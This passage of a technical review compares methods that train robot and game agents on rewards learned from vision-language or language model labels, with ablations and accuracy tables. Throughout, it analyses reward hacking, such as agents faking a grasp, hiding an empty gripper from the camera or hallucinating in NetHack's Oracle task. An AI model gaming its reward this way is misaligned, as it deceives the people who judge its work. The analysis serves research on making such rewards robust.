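One of ONI's ablations shows that the choice of messages to label can determine whether the agent learns. In one ranking version, the system kept only one copy of each message and drew pairs from about 70,000 different messages. The blank message, which the agent sees constantly, then appeared in only about one of every 35,000 pairs, and the agent failed to learn. When the system kept every repetition, the agent learned. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward model has to be most reliable on what the agent sees most often. This supports sampling messages for labelling in proportion to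 the agent's experience, but both versions made their labels during training, so the ablation does not test labels made in advance.

None of the ablations changes timing alone. A direct test would be to save all the labels from a finished ONI run, train a reward model on them, freeze it, and train a new agent with it from the start. The messages, annotator and question would be the same as in the original run. If the new agent did worse, the timing of the labels would be the likely reason.

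Motif's labels were made before its own agent started to learn, but they covered ten stages of other agents' training, so they already included many of the situations that a better player reaches. This helps explain why Motif succeeded when agents trained on early labels alone did poorly in the 2017 comparison. Motif's four tasks also take place near the start of NetHack, where messages repeat often and one such as "You kill the newt!" is a good sign for both beginners and experts.

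The results also don't show that ONI removed any particular error. Zheng and colleagues measured success and progress in the game, but not label accuracy or the rate of false positives. The Oracle task could have been informative because its reward hack was already known, but they kept the original check and didn't report how their agents reached the goal. ONI's lower success rate there could mean that its agents were weaker or that fewer of them learned to hallucinate.

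*MaestroMotif* came closer to a second round of labelling. Its annotator labelled games played by a Motif-trained agent, along with human games. New agents trained on those labels reached the Oracle's level in 29% of games, compared with 2% for Motif trained on that task. However, *MaestroMotif* also split the game into five skills and had a language model write a program to switch between them, so the improvement can't be credited to the new labels.

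Work from 2026 addresses other questions. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) uses Motif as a baseline for a system that builds reusable symbolic models of its environment. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language agents on changes in NetHack's score, with no learned reward. Because a higher score doesn't always bring a player closer to winning, the paper also reports a measure of progress based on human games.

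## Labels collected throughout training from pairs of images

Like ONI, *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects labels during training, but it labels camera images, mostly of simulated robots. Its annotators were Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V. Both are weak by present standards, but several later systems build on the same algorithm.

### The training loop

The policy and the reward model start with random weights, and training then repeats these steps:

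1. The agent acts, and the system stores every camera image. The policy trains on rewards from the current reward model.
2. After a fixed number of steps, the system draws pairs of images at random from the store.
3. The vision-language model describes both images and any difference between them that matters for the goal, such as "to open the drawer".
4. A second query contains this description but not the images, and asks which image is closer to the goal. The model can also answer that it is unsure or that there is no difference.
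5. The system discards the undecided pairs and trains the reward model on all the other labels so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model scores one image at a time.
6. The system recomputes every stored reward with the updated reward model.

Asking for a description first led to better agents on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it. However, the final answer can only use what the description mentions. If the description leaves out a small gap at the top of a drawer, the second query can't recover that detail.

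| Task | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fold a cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Straighten a rope, move a glass of water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |

The labels only loosely reflect the agent's current behaviour, because the pairs come from the whole store of images. ONI, by contrast, labels the newest messages first. Suppose an agent learning to open a drawer discovers a trick at step 300,000, and every later image shows it. If the store keeps all images, only a quarter of them show the trick by step 400,000. About 250 of the 4,000 pairs labelled by then include an image of it.

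### Results with a transparent robot

The drawer, ball and cube tasks come from Meta-World, and the cloth, rope and water tasks come from SoftGym, a simulator for soft objects and liquids. The policies received exact positions from the simulator, so only the annotator and the reward model used images.

On all seven tasks, RL-VLM-F's agents outperformed agents trained with the other vision-language rewards tested. On six, they did at least as well as agents whose labels came from the true reward. The exception was folding a cloth, where a limit on GPT-4V queries kept the number of labels at 500. On the sweeping task, RL-VLM-F's agents did better than those with true-reward labels. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the true reward, written by hand, gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

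Asking the same annotator for a score between 0 and 1 worked less well. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores gave 0 at every step of a successful attempt, probably because most of the annotator's scores were 0. Comparisons avoid this problem, since a slightly open drawer can still rank above a closed one.

The Meta-World images were unusually easy to judge. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent, moved the camera so that the object was clearly visible near the centre, and started the gripper close to the object. The arm therefore couldn't hide the object, and an agent couldn't earn reward by only appearing to grasp it, as OpenAI's robot hand did. For real robots, they suggest software that paints over the arm, but whatever it painted there would be a guess at what the arm was hiding.

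To measure label accuracy, Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true task progress. The annotator was generally right more often, and wrong or undecided less often, when the difference was larger. The trend was clearest for the pole, the drawer and the ball. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task, but the results appear only as a graph.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) later tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash compares images from ten tasks, including six of RL-VLM-F's seven. On average, 41.6% of its answers were correct, 15.6% wrong and 42.8% undecided. When it made a choice, it was right about 73% of the time.

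As the agent improves, more of its on-policy images are close to success, and these are the hardest to rank. New labels may therefore become less accurate over training, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### What happens to undecided pairs

Discarding a pair of identical images does no harm, because the reward model has to give both the same score. If the images are only nearly identical, such as one of a gripper on a handle and one of a gripper just in front of it, discarding the pair means that other labels determine the gap between their scores. Motif's loss for undecided pairs would instead pull the two scores together.

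Discarding undecided pairs can also hide how often the annotator was undecided. Suppose it compares a pose that hides the object with a visibly empty gripper, and it prefers the pose that hides the object in 40 of 100 comparisons and is undecided in the other 60. If each undecided pair counted as half a win for each side, that pose would win 70%, and training would move the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the system discards the undecided pairs, that pose wins all 40 that remain, and training pushes the gap towards its maximum, which is 2 in RL-VLM-F because its scores lie between −1 and 1.

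If the annotator is undecided every time a hidden pose appears, that pose never enters the reward model's training data. The reward model then extrapolates the pose's score from other images, even though the agent has visited the pose and the system has queried the annotator about it.

### Labels for a fixed robot dataset

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to recorded data. Its system, Offline RL-VLM-F, labels pairs of images from a fixed dataset, trains a reward model on the labels and uses that model to score every recorded step. It then trains a policy on the scored data with offline reinforcement learning.

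The main test used a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. The data came from an earlier study with real people and contained 485 attempts, some of them failures, with 26,158 steps in total. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of images, while the reward model and the policy received point clouds, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth camera. The reward model therefore had depth information that GPT-4o lacked, but it still learned from GPT-4o's judgments.

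The test used a manikin and a second robot arm in place of the person. On the manikin, the Offline RL-VLM-F policy and a policy trained to imitate the same data both covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, which is shaped quite differently from a human arm, Offline RL-VLM-F covered 83% and the imitation policy 32%, averaged over 15 trials each. The imitation policy kept pushing forward instead of following the forearm, so the garment often got stuck.

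This result is good evidence that the policy generalised to a robot arm unlike any in its data, but it does not show whether the reward would have been correct for that arm. The reward model scored only the recorded steps, and the system neither labelled the new attempts nor trained on them.

Venkataraman and colleagues also tested the method in simulation, reusing preference labels from RL-VLM-F. The table shows the percentage of attempts that opened a drawer. The last column gives the results when every recorded step earned the same reward.

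| Source of the recorded data | True reward | Learned reward | Same reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 99 | 91 | 19 |
| Partly trained agent | 95 | 85 | 84 |
| Fully trained agent | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The learned reward made a large difference only with random data. When the recorded behaviour is already good, a constant reward does nearly as well, because the policy mostly copies that behaviour.

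The paper tests the effect of wrong labels by flipping some labels in a set of correct comparisons. With random data on the drawer task, success was 99% with a quarter of the labels flipped, 51% with half and 0% with three quarters. With data from the partly trained agent, flipping a quarter reduced success to 52%. When the flips were mostly in pairs of similar states, as a vision-language model's errors are, success with random data was 0%. The paper doesn't give the overall share of labels flipped in that version, so the failure may be due to the number of flips rather than which pairs were flipped.

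GPT-4o's mistakes on the dressing task had several causes. From some camera angles, it failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. Early progress was often too slight for it to detect, and frames from neighbouring steps gave noisy labels. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore compared only frames that were a minimum number of steps apart. This makes the labels more accurate, but the reward model gets no direct comparison between successive moments, such as just before and just after a sleeve catches.

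### Ratings in place of comparisons

In ERL-VLM, Gemini rates one image or segment of behaviour at a time, from "very bad" to "very good", so there are no undecided pairs. Luu and colleagues point out that every query then produces a usable label.

Ratings are imbalanced across classes, as the barrier-hit labels were. Early in training, a batch of examples may contain only "bad" ratings, so ERL-VLM includes examples of every rating in each batch and gives rare ratings more weight.

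Its other change, training with mean absolute error, limits the influence of implausible labels. If the reward model gives a label a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, nearly seven times the loss for a label with a probability of 50%. Mean absolute error is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the label's probability, so the loss for the implausible label is only about twice as large. This helps with isolated mistakes but not with systematic ones.

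With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM did better than RL-VLM-F and the other vision-language rewards on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, of which three were in Meta-World and four in ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent moves around and handles objects. Its "good" and "bad" ratings during successful attempts, measured only against whether the task was complete, were right 90% of the time for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for the ball.

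ERL-VLM, which uses ratings, did not keep its advantage over comparisons in a wider test. Ni and colleagues ran it and the comparison-based RL-VLM-F on seven Meta-World tasks, with a newer Gemini model and about 5,000 labels each. RL-VLM-F averaged 56.8% success and ERL-VLM averaged 37.0%. ERL-VLM addresses random annotator error and the scarcity of good examples, but a hidden object makes a rating as uncertain as a comparison.

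### Three frames and no reward model

A single image can't show whether a drawer is opening or closing. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each segment. Their system, PLARE, compared 10,000 pairs of segments from a fixed dataset of 2,500 attempts, about half of them successful.

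PLARE also removes the reward model. It replaces the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with

S(σ) = α Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

where σ is a segment, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action, and α sets the scale. Training therefore makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Since no network scores new states, there is no learned reward that can overrate them, but the policy can still make mistakes there.

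PLARE averaged 70.0% success on four Meta-World tasks, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F and 78.3% for the same type of training with correct labels. Both PLARE and RL-VLM-F used the same three-frame labels, so the gain comes from how the policy learns from them. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra frames. As with the frames chosen for success labels, using three was a compromise between detail and the time each query takes.

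Gemini's labels were 69 to 81% accurate, and it left 3 to 36% of pairs undecided, depending on the task. Luu and colleagues trained PLARE with and without the undecided pairs. Leaving them out raised the success rate by 1 to 5 points on each task, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The test doesn't separate pairs with hidden objects from pairs whose members are equally good, so it doesn't show whether discarding pairs is harmless when an object's pose is hidden.

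### A coded reward alongside the labels

CoRe gives the agent the sum of two rewards. A language model writes the first as code that uses information the images may not contain, such as the measured positions of the gripper and the object. The second comes from a network trained on a vision-language model's comparisons of short clips.

For each comparison, the annotator receives three frames from each clip, an image of the start and an image of the goal. It also estimates how important each frame is, which helps the network assign credit within a clip. The language model regularly proposes four new versions of the code, and the system keeps the one that agrees best with the preference labels.

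Comparing clips raised the share of correct labels from 41.6% to 51.5% and reduced undecided answers from 42.8% to 33.5%. The share of wrong labels hardly changed, falling from 15.6% to 15.0%, so clips mainly helped the annotator with pairs it would otherwise have left undecided.

The table gives average success on seven Meta-World tasks, calculated from the results for each task.

| Reward | Average success (%) |
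|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 56.8 |
| CoRe, network trained on clips only | 59.0 |
| CoRe, first version of the code only | 53.2 |
| CoRe, code after four updates only | 83.4 |
| CoRe, both rewards | 99.0 |

CoRe used 500 labels per task and RL-VLM-F used 5,000. The network CoRe trained on clips did about as well as RL-VLM-F, but most of the improvement in success required the code. The code can read an object's position even when no camera shows the object, which addresses partial observability, but only if that position is measured. The simulator supplied the measurements in training. For the tests on a real arm, Ni and colleagues attached printed markers to objects or tracked coloured points.

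They also made the simulated robot transparent in the images, as in RL-VLM-F, so they did not test the labels on images where the arm blocks the view.

### Labels that only guide an existing reward

VLM-PBRS limits the damage that a wrong label can do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, assume that the environment already gives a correct reward for success but that the agent rarely finds it. They train a network on image comparisons and use its score Φ(s), which they call the potential, only to add

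F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from state s to state s′. Over an attempt of T steps, all the intermediate scores cancel:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The method sets the potential of the final state to 0, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the labels.

Suppose the network wrongly gives a false grasp a potential of 0.8 and every other state 0, and γ is 0.99. The agent gains 0.792 when it enters the pose, loses 0.008 for every step it stays there and loses 0.8 when it leaves or the attempt ends. After discounting, these add up to zero. If the network's score were the reward, as in RL-VLM-F, the agent would receive 0.8 at every step it spent in the pose.

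Müller and Kudenko used small models as annotators, the 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. For comparison, they also added RL-VLM-F's reward to the true reward. This combination interfered with learning on three of five tasks (pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch), whereas agents learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the true reward alone on all five.

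In a further test on opening a door, a program supplied labels with a chosen accuracy. Agents eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, and the labels clearly sped up learning once they were at least 60% accurate. The method thus reduces the harm from annotator errors but does not correct them. It also needs a reliable signal of success. If that signal came from the same annotator, the guarantee would preserve the annotator's mistakes.

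Müller and Kudenko also found a large bias towards the second image. On four Meta-World tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image in 81 to 94% of pairs, although each pair appeared in both orders. Its accuracy was 48 to 59%, while always choosing the second image would have given 49.5%. Qwen3-VL was 60 to 75% accurate on three kitchen tasks.

Randomly ordering the images in each pair turns the labeller's bias toward the second image into noise, because each image comes second about half the time. More labels can then average out the noise. A relabelling round that always placed the newer image second would train the reward model to give higher rewards to whatever the agent had started doing recently.

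### Difficult pairs for a better annotator

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, which uses a model similar to CLIP to compare segments and sends only uncertain pairs to a more reliable but more expensive annotator. This annotator, which the paper calls an oracle, can be a person or a large vision-language model.

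ROVED measures how far the vision-language model's label disagrees with the reward model's prediction. For a label that picks a winner, this disagreement is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. It is 0.1 if P is 90%, and 3.0 if P is 5%. ROVED keeps the label when the disagreement is small and reverses it when the disagreement is very large. Pairs in between can go to the oracle for labelling, within a fixed budget. The oracle's answers then train both the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model.

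On Meta-World tasks, ROVED performed as well as or better than PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer oracle labels. PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, gets all its labels from the oracle. When Ghosh and colleagues reused an adapted annotator on related tasks, the total reduction in oracle labels was 75 to 90%.

ROVED addresses annotator errors that the reward model can detect. If the annotator and the reward model both overrate a pose that hides the object, they agree, and ROVED keeps the wrong label without querying the oracle. Even when ROVED does query the oracle, an oracle that receives the same view may make the same mistake.

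### The missing comparison with a single round

RL-VLM-F, ERL-VLM, CoRe and VLM-PBRS all collect labels while the agent learns. None of the papers that introduced them compares this with collecting the same number of labels in the first round and then stopping, so the separate effect of repeated labelling is unmeasured.

Some experiments come close to testing whether later rounds of labelling help, but none isolates their effect. Müller and Kudenko varied the number of labels per round and found that five gave the worst results, while 10, 20 and 40 were about equally good, but all four versions continued labelling on the same schedule. In ALFRED, ERL-VLM used about 1,000 labels before the agent began to practise and up to 500 afterwards, but there are no results for agents that had only the first 1,000. CoRe's code improved over successive updates, but each update both rewrote the code and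 used a larger set of labels.

Offline RL-VLM-F and PLARE don't fill the gap either. They label fixed datasets and learn from them with different algorithms, so a difference between their results and RL-VLM-F's could have many causes.

The 2017 experiments with human preferences compared labels collected only at the start with labels collected throughout training, but those labels were computed from the true reward. A similar test of RL-VLM-F could run two agents on the drawer task for a million steps with 10,000 labels each. One would receive 40 labels every 4,000 steps, as usual. The other would receive all 10,000 after the first 4,000 steps and then train against a frozen reward. If the robot stayed visible in the images, the test could also measure how often each reward model gives too high a reward to poses in which the arm hides the handle.

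## Adding labels from the policy's own attempts: measured comparisons

The outcome of a relabelling round depends on who labels, when, and which attempts they label. Several experiments change one of these factors and keep most of the others the same.

### The same attempts with different annotators

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two annotators on the same attempts. On each of four tasks, a policy trained on demonstrations made 60 attempts on a real robot. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and a Large Reward Model (LRM) then scored them with the same prompts. The LRM was a version of Qwen3-VL-8B further trained to judge progress on videos from 24 datasets, with elapsed time as the label.

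Each annotator scored up to ten frames per attempt, half of them from near the end, and the researchers averaged the three highest scores. They included the most convincing attempts more than once in the training data, cut other promising ones off shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. The policy then learned to imitate what remained. The table gives its success rate in per cent over 60 trials.

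| Task | Before retraining | Ordinary Qwen3-VL's scores | LRM's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue out of a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The ordinary model's scores raised success on two tasks but cut it by 11.6 points on the can task (from 26 successes to 19) and 28.4 points on the drawer task (from 28 to 11). The can result could be chance, but the drawer result is too large a drop for that. The LRM's scores for the same 60 drawer attempts raised success, so the attempts contained useful behaviour and the ordinary model selected badly from them.

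The tissue task shows that a policy can gain a lot from a few good examples. If the 60 recorded attempts succeeded about as often as the later trials, only about five were worth copying. Both annotators apparently found enough of them to improve the policy, perhaps because a tissue outside its box is easy to see.

Comparing the two annotators is fairer than comparing either with the starting policy, because the experiment had no control policy trained on all 60 attempts without scores. The experiment retrains the policy rather than the reward model, so it tests whether an annotator's labels on new attempts are good enough to learn from. A reward model trained on the same labels would learn the same mistakes. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation limits the harm from wrong labels, because the policy can only copy what it has already done.

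The choice of annotator mattered in reinforcement learning too. Lee and colleagues, who developed RoboReward, trained a real robot arm for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks, starting from the same policy each time. Either a person or one of two models judged each new attempt when it ended. The table gives the percentage of 20 trials that succeeded.

| Who judged the attempts | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
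|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward-8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

All the labels in these runs were for the policy's own attempts. On the monkey task, the policy trained with Gemini's labels had one more success in 20 trials than the starting policy, while the one trained with a person's labels had 14 more. The person answered yes or no and the models gave grades from 1 to 5, so the labels differed in more than accuracy. Even so, labelling the policy's own attempts was clearly not enough to ensure improvement.

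A reward model can judge a new policy's attempts more accurately than the old policy's. In simulation, Wu and colleagues trained a policy against a frozen LRM, then tested the LRM on 80 attempts from before and after training. Its AUROC for progress was 0.874 on the old policy's attempts and 0.950 on the new policy's. They attribute the increase to the new policy reaching advanced and successful states more often. But training had raised success only from 55.6% to 58.9%, so the policy may not have changed enough to expose new errors. A reward model can also have a high overall AUROC and still overrate a particular failure, as happened in CriticHack.

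### The same number of labels in one round or several

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) compared one round of labelling with several, but the agent received the game's true reward, not one defined by the labels. The labels trained one network, g, to turn an image into named facts called concepts, such as where a key is or whether a door is open. A second network, f, chooses an action from those concepts alone, so the policy is π(s) = f(g(s)).

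LICORICE divides a fixed budget of labels among several rounds. In each round, the current policy plays the game and the system keeps a random sample of the images, which avoids long runs of near-copies. Several trial versions of the network g predict the concepts in these images, and the annotator labels the images for which their predictions differ most. Then g trains on all the labels so far and stays fixed while f trains on the game.

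A program supplied nearly perfect labels for this comparison. One version of the agent received its whole labelling budget in the first round, and the other received the same budget over two to five rounds. Concept error is the share of concept predictions that are wrong, except in pole balancing, where it is the mean squared error. Reward is reported as a fraction of what an agent earns when it always has the correct concepts.

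| Game | Labels | Rounds | Concept error, one round | Concept error, several rounds | Reward, one round | Reward, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 500 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Unlock a door | 300 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Avoid obstacles | 300 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Later labels made the largest difference in pole balancing. An inexperienced agent soon loses control of the pole, so its images don't show the small movements of an agent that can keep the pole up. One round was enough in the obstacle game, where the agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each game based on its results, which slightly favours the version with several rounds. The comparison is still good evidence that correct labels are more useful when some come from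 later behaviour.

The results differed when GPT-4o, a weak annotator by present standards, supplied the labels. The last column shows what the agent achieved with the same number of correct labels.

| Game | Labels | Rounds with GPT-4o | GPT-4o's error | Agent's error, GPT-4o's labels | Agent's error, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 100 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Unlock a door | 200 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
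| Unlock a door | 300 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Avoid obstacles | 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Avoid obstacles | 200 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Avoid obstacles | 300 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 1,000 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 1,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In the door game, extra labels reduced the agent's error from 0.45 to 0.31, almost exactly GPT-4o's own error rate. Correct labels reduced it to 0.05. In the obstacle game, which used a single round of labelling, the error was 0.13 with both 200 and 300 of GPT-4o's labels. Those runs show the limit of adding more labels in one round, but they don't test whether labels from a later round would help.

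The annotator's error rate is not a strict limit on the agent's, though. In Pong, the agent made fewer errors than GPT-4o, possibly because some of GPT-4o's mistakes were random and averaged out. The agent still played poorly, earning only 13% of the maximum reward. In boxing, the error stayed at 98% even with three times as many labels.

GPT-4o mislabelled some things that were visible in the image. It was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, although the door disappears from the picture when it opens. In pole balancing, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle almost perfectly but their speeds badly, even with four consecutive frames. Choosing images on which the versions of g disagree does not correct mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because every version learns the same mistake and they all agree.

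Ye and colleagues did not compare one round of labelling with several using the same number of GPT-4o labels, so the benefit of later rounds is established only for correct labels. An agent with a learned reward could be rewarded when an image is misread, whereas in LICORICE a misread image usually reduces the agent's true reward.

### Adding failures to the prompt or the training data

A reward model can also learn from the failures of other policies. *Position* tested this with RoboArena, a collection of real-robot attempts scored by people. It used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each and measured how often a reward model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person, which guessing would do half the time. Three reward models were right 72 to 77% of the time when the robot had to pick up and place objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time when it had to use tools.

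Adding written descriptions of common failures to GPT-5's prompt made little difference. Adding images of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but accuracy on tool use and pouring improved only when the examples also included a reward for each moment.

Those rewards came from GPT-5, not people. GPT-5 scored the same pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the person had. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. One human comparison can therefore pick out a correct answer that the model gives only occasionally. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of ranking the pair correctly, ten answers include at least one correct ranking 65% of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake, more answers don't help. Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the scores fall at the right moment.

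The prompt template has space for three failure descriptions per task, but the paper doesn't give the number of failure videos in each prompt. It says the failure examples reduce harmful false positives, but it reports ranking accuracy, which also improves when a model stops underrating good attempts. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. No agent was trained on the resulting scores.

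*Position* also argues that missing evidence can't fully explain why the models overrate failures, because people judged the attempts correctly without touch or force sensors. That argument is reasonable for visible mistakes such as spilled nuts, but weaker for hidden contacts, because an evaluator near the robot may see more than its cameras record.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of including failures in the training data. Besides RoboArena, they used a large collection of successful demonstrations from other robots, and made failed examples from these by pairing them with wrong instructions or cutting the videos short. Language and vision-language models wrote and checked the new instructions and grades.

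The researchers trained RoboReward-4B on three versions of the data. The table gives the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Error on all tests | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus wrong instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus wrong instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

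The manufactured failures greatly reduced the overall error but not the error on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, all from one type of robot, are too narrow to train a general reward model. Without manufactured failures, every demonstration from the other robots has the top grade of 5, so the model can learn to give a 5 to anything that looks like one of them.

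However, the tests outside RoboArena contain failures made by the same two methods, although people checked their labels. A model trained on such failures has an advantage on those tests, and the RoboArena column shows no sign that the advantage extends to natural failures. SOLE-R1 provides better evidence that training on manufactured failures helps, because removing them from its training data increased reward hacking in agents.

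A reward model can also adapt during training without an annotator. PROGRESSOR, a 2025 system for estimating progress, refines its estimates online through self-supervision, computing its training targets from the data without a foundation model to label new observations. No label marks a false grasp as false, so whether such a method lowers the reward for one depends on the rule that produces the targets.

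### Retraining on old comparisons

Researchers have studied changing policies in more detail with language models. The model's replies correspond to the robot's behaviour, and the annotator can read each reply in full, so these experiments provide more evidence about coverage and annotator error than about partial observability.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained a reward model without any new replies or labels. Their method gives old comparisons more weight if the current language model would be likely to write the same replies. For a prompt s, a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, the weight is

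w = π_now(a | s) π_now(b | s) / (π_old(a | s) π_old(b | s)).

If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write reply a, and twice as likely to write reply b, the comparison between them gets six times the weight. This helps when a reward model is too simple to fit every comparison, because training then prioritizes the replies the current model is more likely to write. Reweighting can't correct for a new trick if the old data contain no example of it.

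A larger reward model stood in for the human annotator and also judged the results. On a summarisation task, a small language model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after training with two corrections of the reward model. Training with corrections did better than ordinary training in all six combinations of task and language model.

Much of that gain may come from a change to the penalty that keeps the language model from moving too far, rather than from the reward model. Ordinary training measures the distance from the original model, but this method measures it from the latest version. In a test with one run per method, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. Changing only the penalty and keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain.

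The researchers also made the weights nearly equal by raising them to the power of 0.001, because very unequal weights make training noisy. A comparison with a ratio of 1,000 would then count only 0.7% more than one with a ratio of 1. The reweighted labels are therefore even less likely to explain most of the improvement.

RLP-SPG, one of the methods that Ackermann and colleagues used for comparison, is closer to a relabelling round. It samples new replies from the current language model, gives them synthetic labels and retrains the reward model. It did worse than ordinary training with the original reward model in three of four tests, for example 72.8% against 80.5% for one model on summarisation. The researchers had to write their own version of RLP-SPG, and most of these results come from single runs. The results suggest that fallible labels on new data can do harm, but they do not measure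 how often this happens.

Reweighting would not correct the labelling error caused by the hidden gripper in the first section. The formula assumes that a given pair of replies gets the same label whichever model wrote them, which is reasonable when the annotator reads the whole text. But the same image of the gripper meant a real grasp 30% of the time under the old policy and 5% under the new one, so giving the old images more weight would preserve the outdated 30%. Correcting the error requires new labels based on better evidence, or at least weights that account for the whole attempt that led to each image.

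### Assuming that newer replies are better

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model on new replies that no annotator has compared. The method first trains a language model on the reward model's rankings. It then pairs a reply from the updated language model with one from the previous version, labels the newer reply as better, and trains the reward model on these pairs. A filter removes pairs in which the current reward model scores the older reply much higher.

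The new comparisons alone made the reward model slightly worse. The best results came from mixing them with earlier comparisons that the original reward model had labelled. The researchers suggest that the earlier comparisons preserve what the model had learned, while the new ones add information about better replies. Using only the earlier comparisons lowered the language model's results by 6.3 and 3.5 points on two chat benchmarks.

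With the mixture, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 84.7% to 87.0% over two rounds. Nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 98.2%. The language model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, was 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of similar training against a fixed reward model. Assumed labels can therefore help while the policy is actually improving.

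This can fail, as Shi and colleagues showed when they divided the same prompts among four rounds instead of two and measured the win rate after each.

| Round | How often the reward model preferred the new version (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

In the fourth round, the reward model still preferred the new version more than half the time, but GPT-4 judged that version worse than the third. Another update would have trained the reward model to prefer these worse replies. The method stops training when the reward model prefers the new version less than 60% of the time, so it kept the third version. One run doesn't show that 60% is a good threshold elsewhere.

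The assumption would be especially risky for a robot. Suppose the robot has just learned to block the camera's view of its empty gripper. Its latest attempts would then count as better than earlier ones that didn't block the view. The filter wouldn't remove these pairs, because the reward model also overrates the new behaviour.

### New human labels for a newer image generator

*HPSv3++* (2026) tests retraining on images, which brings it closer to visual rewards for robots. It starts from HPSv3, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, mostly from older generators. When an image generator was trained against HPSv3, its images became more alike, and the standard deviation of the scores for images made from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

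The researchers had people compare pairs of images from a newer generator, Qwen-Image, and judge which looked better and which matched the prompt more closely. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of the reward model got right. All three versions use the same underlying vision-language model.

| Training | Older and mixed generators | Qwen-Image, appearance | Qwen-Image, match to prompt |
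|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
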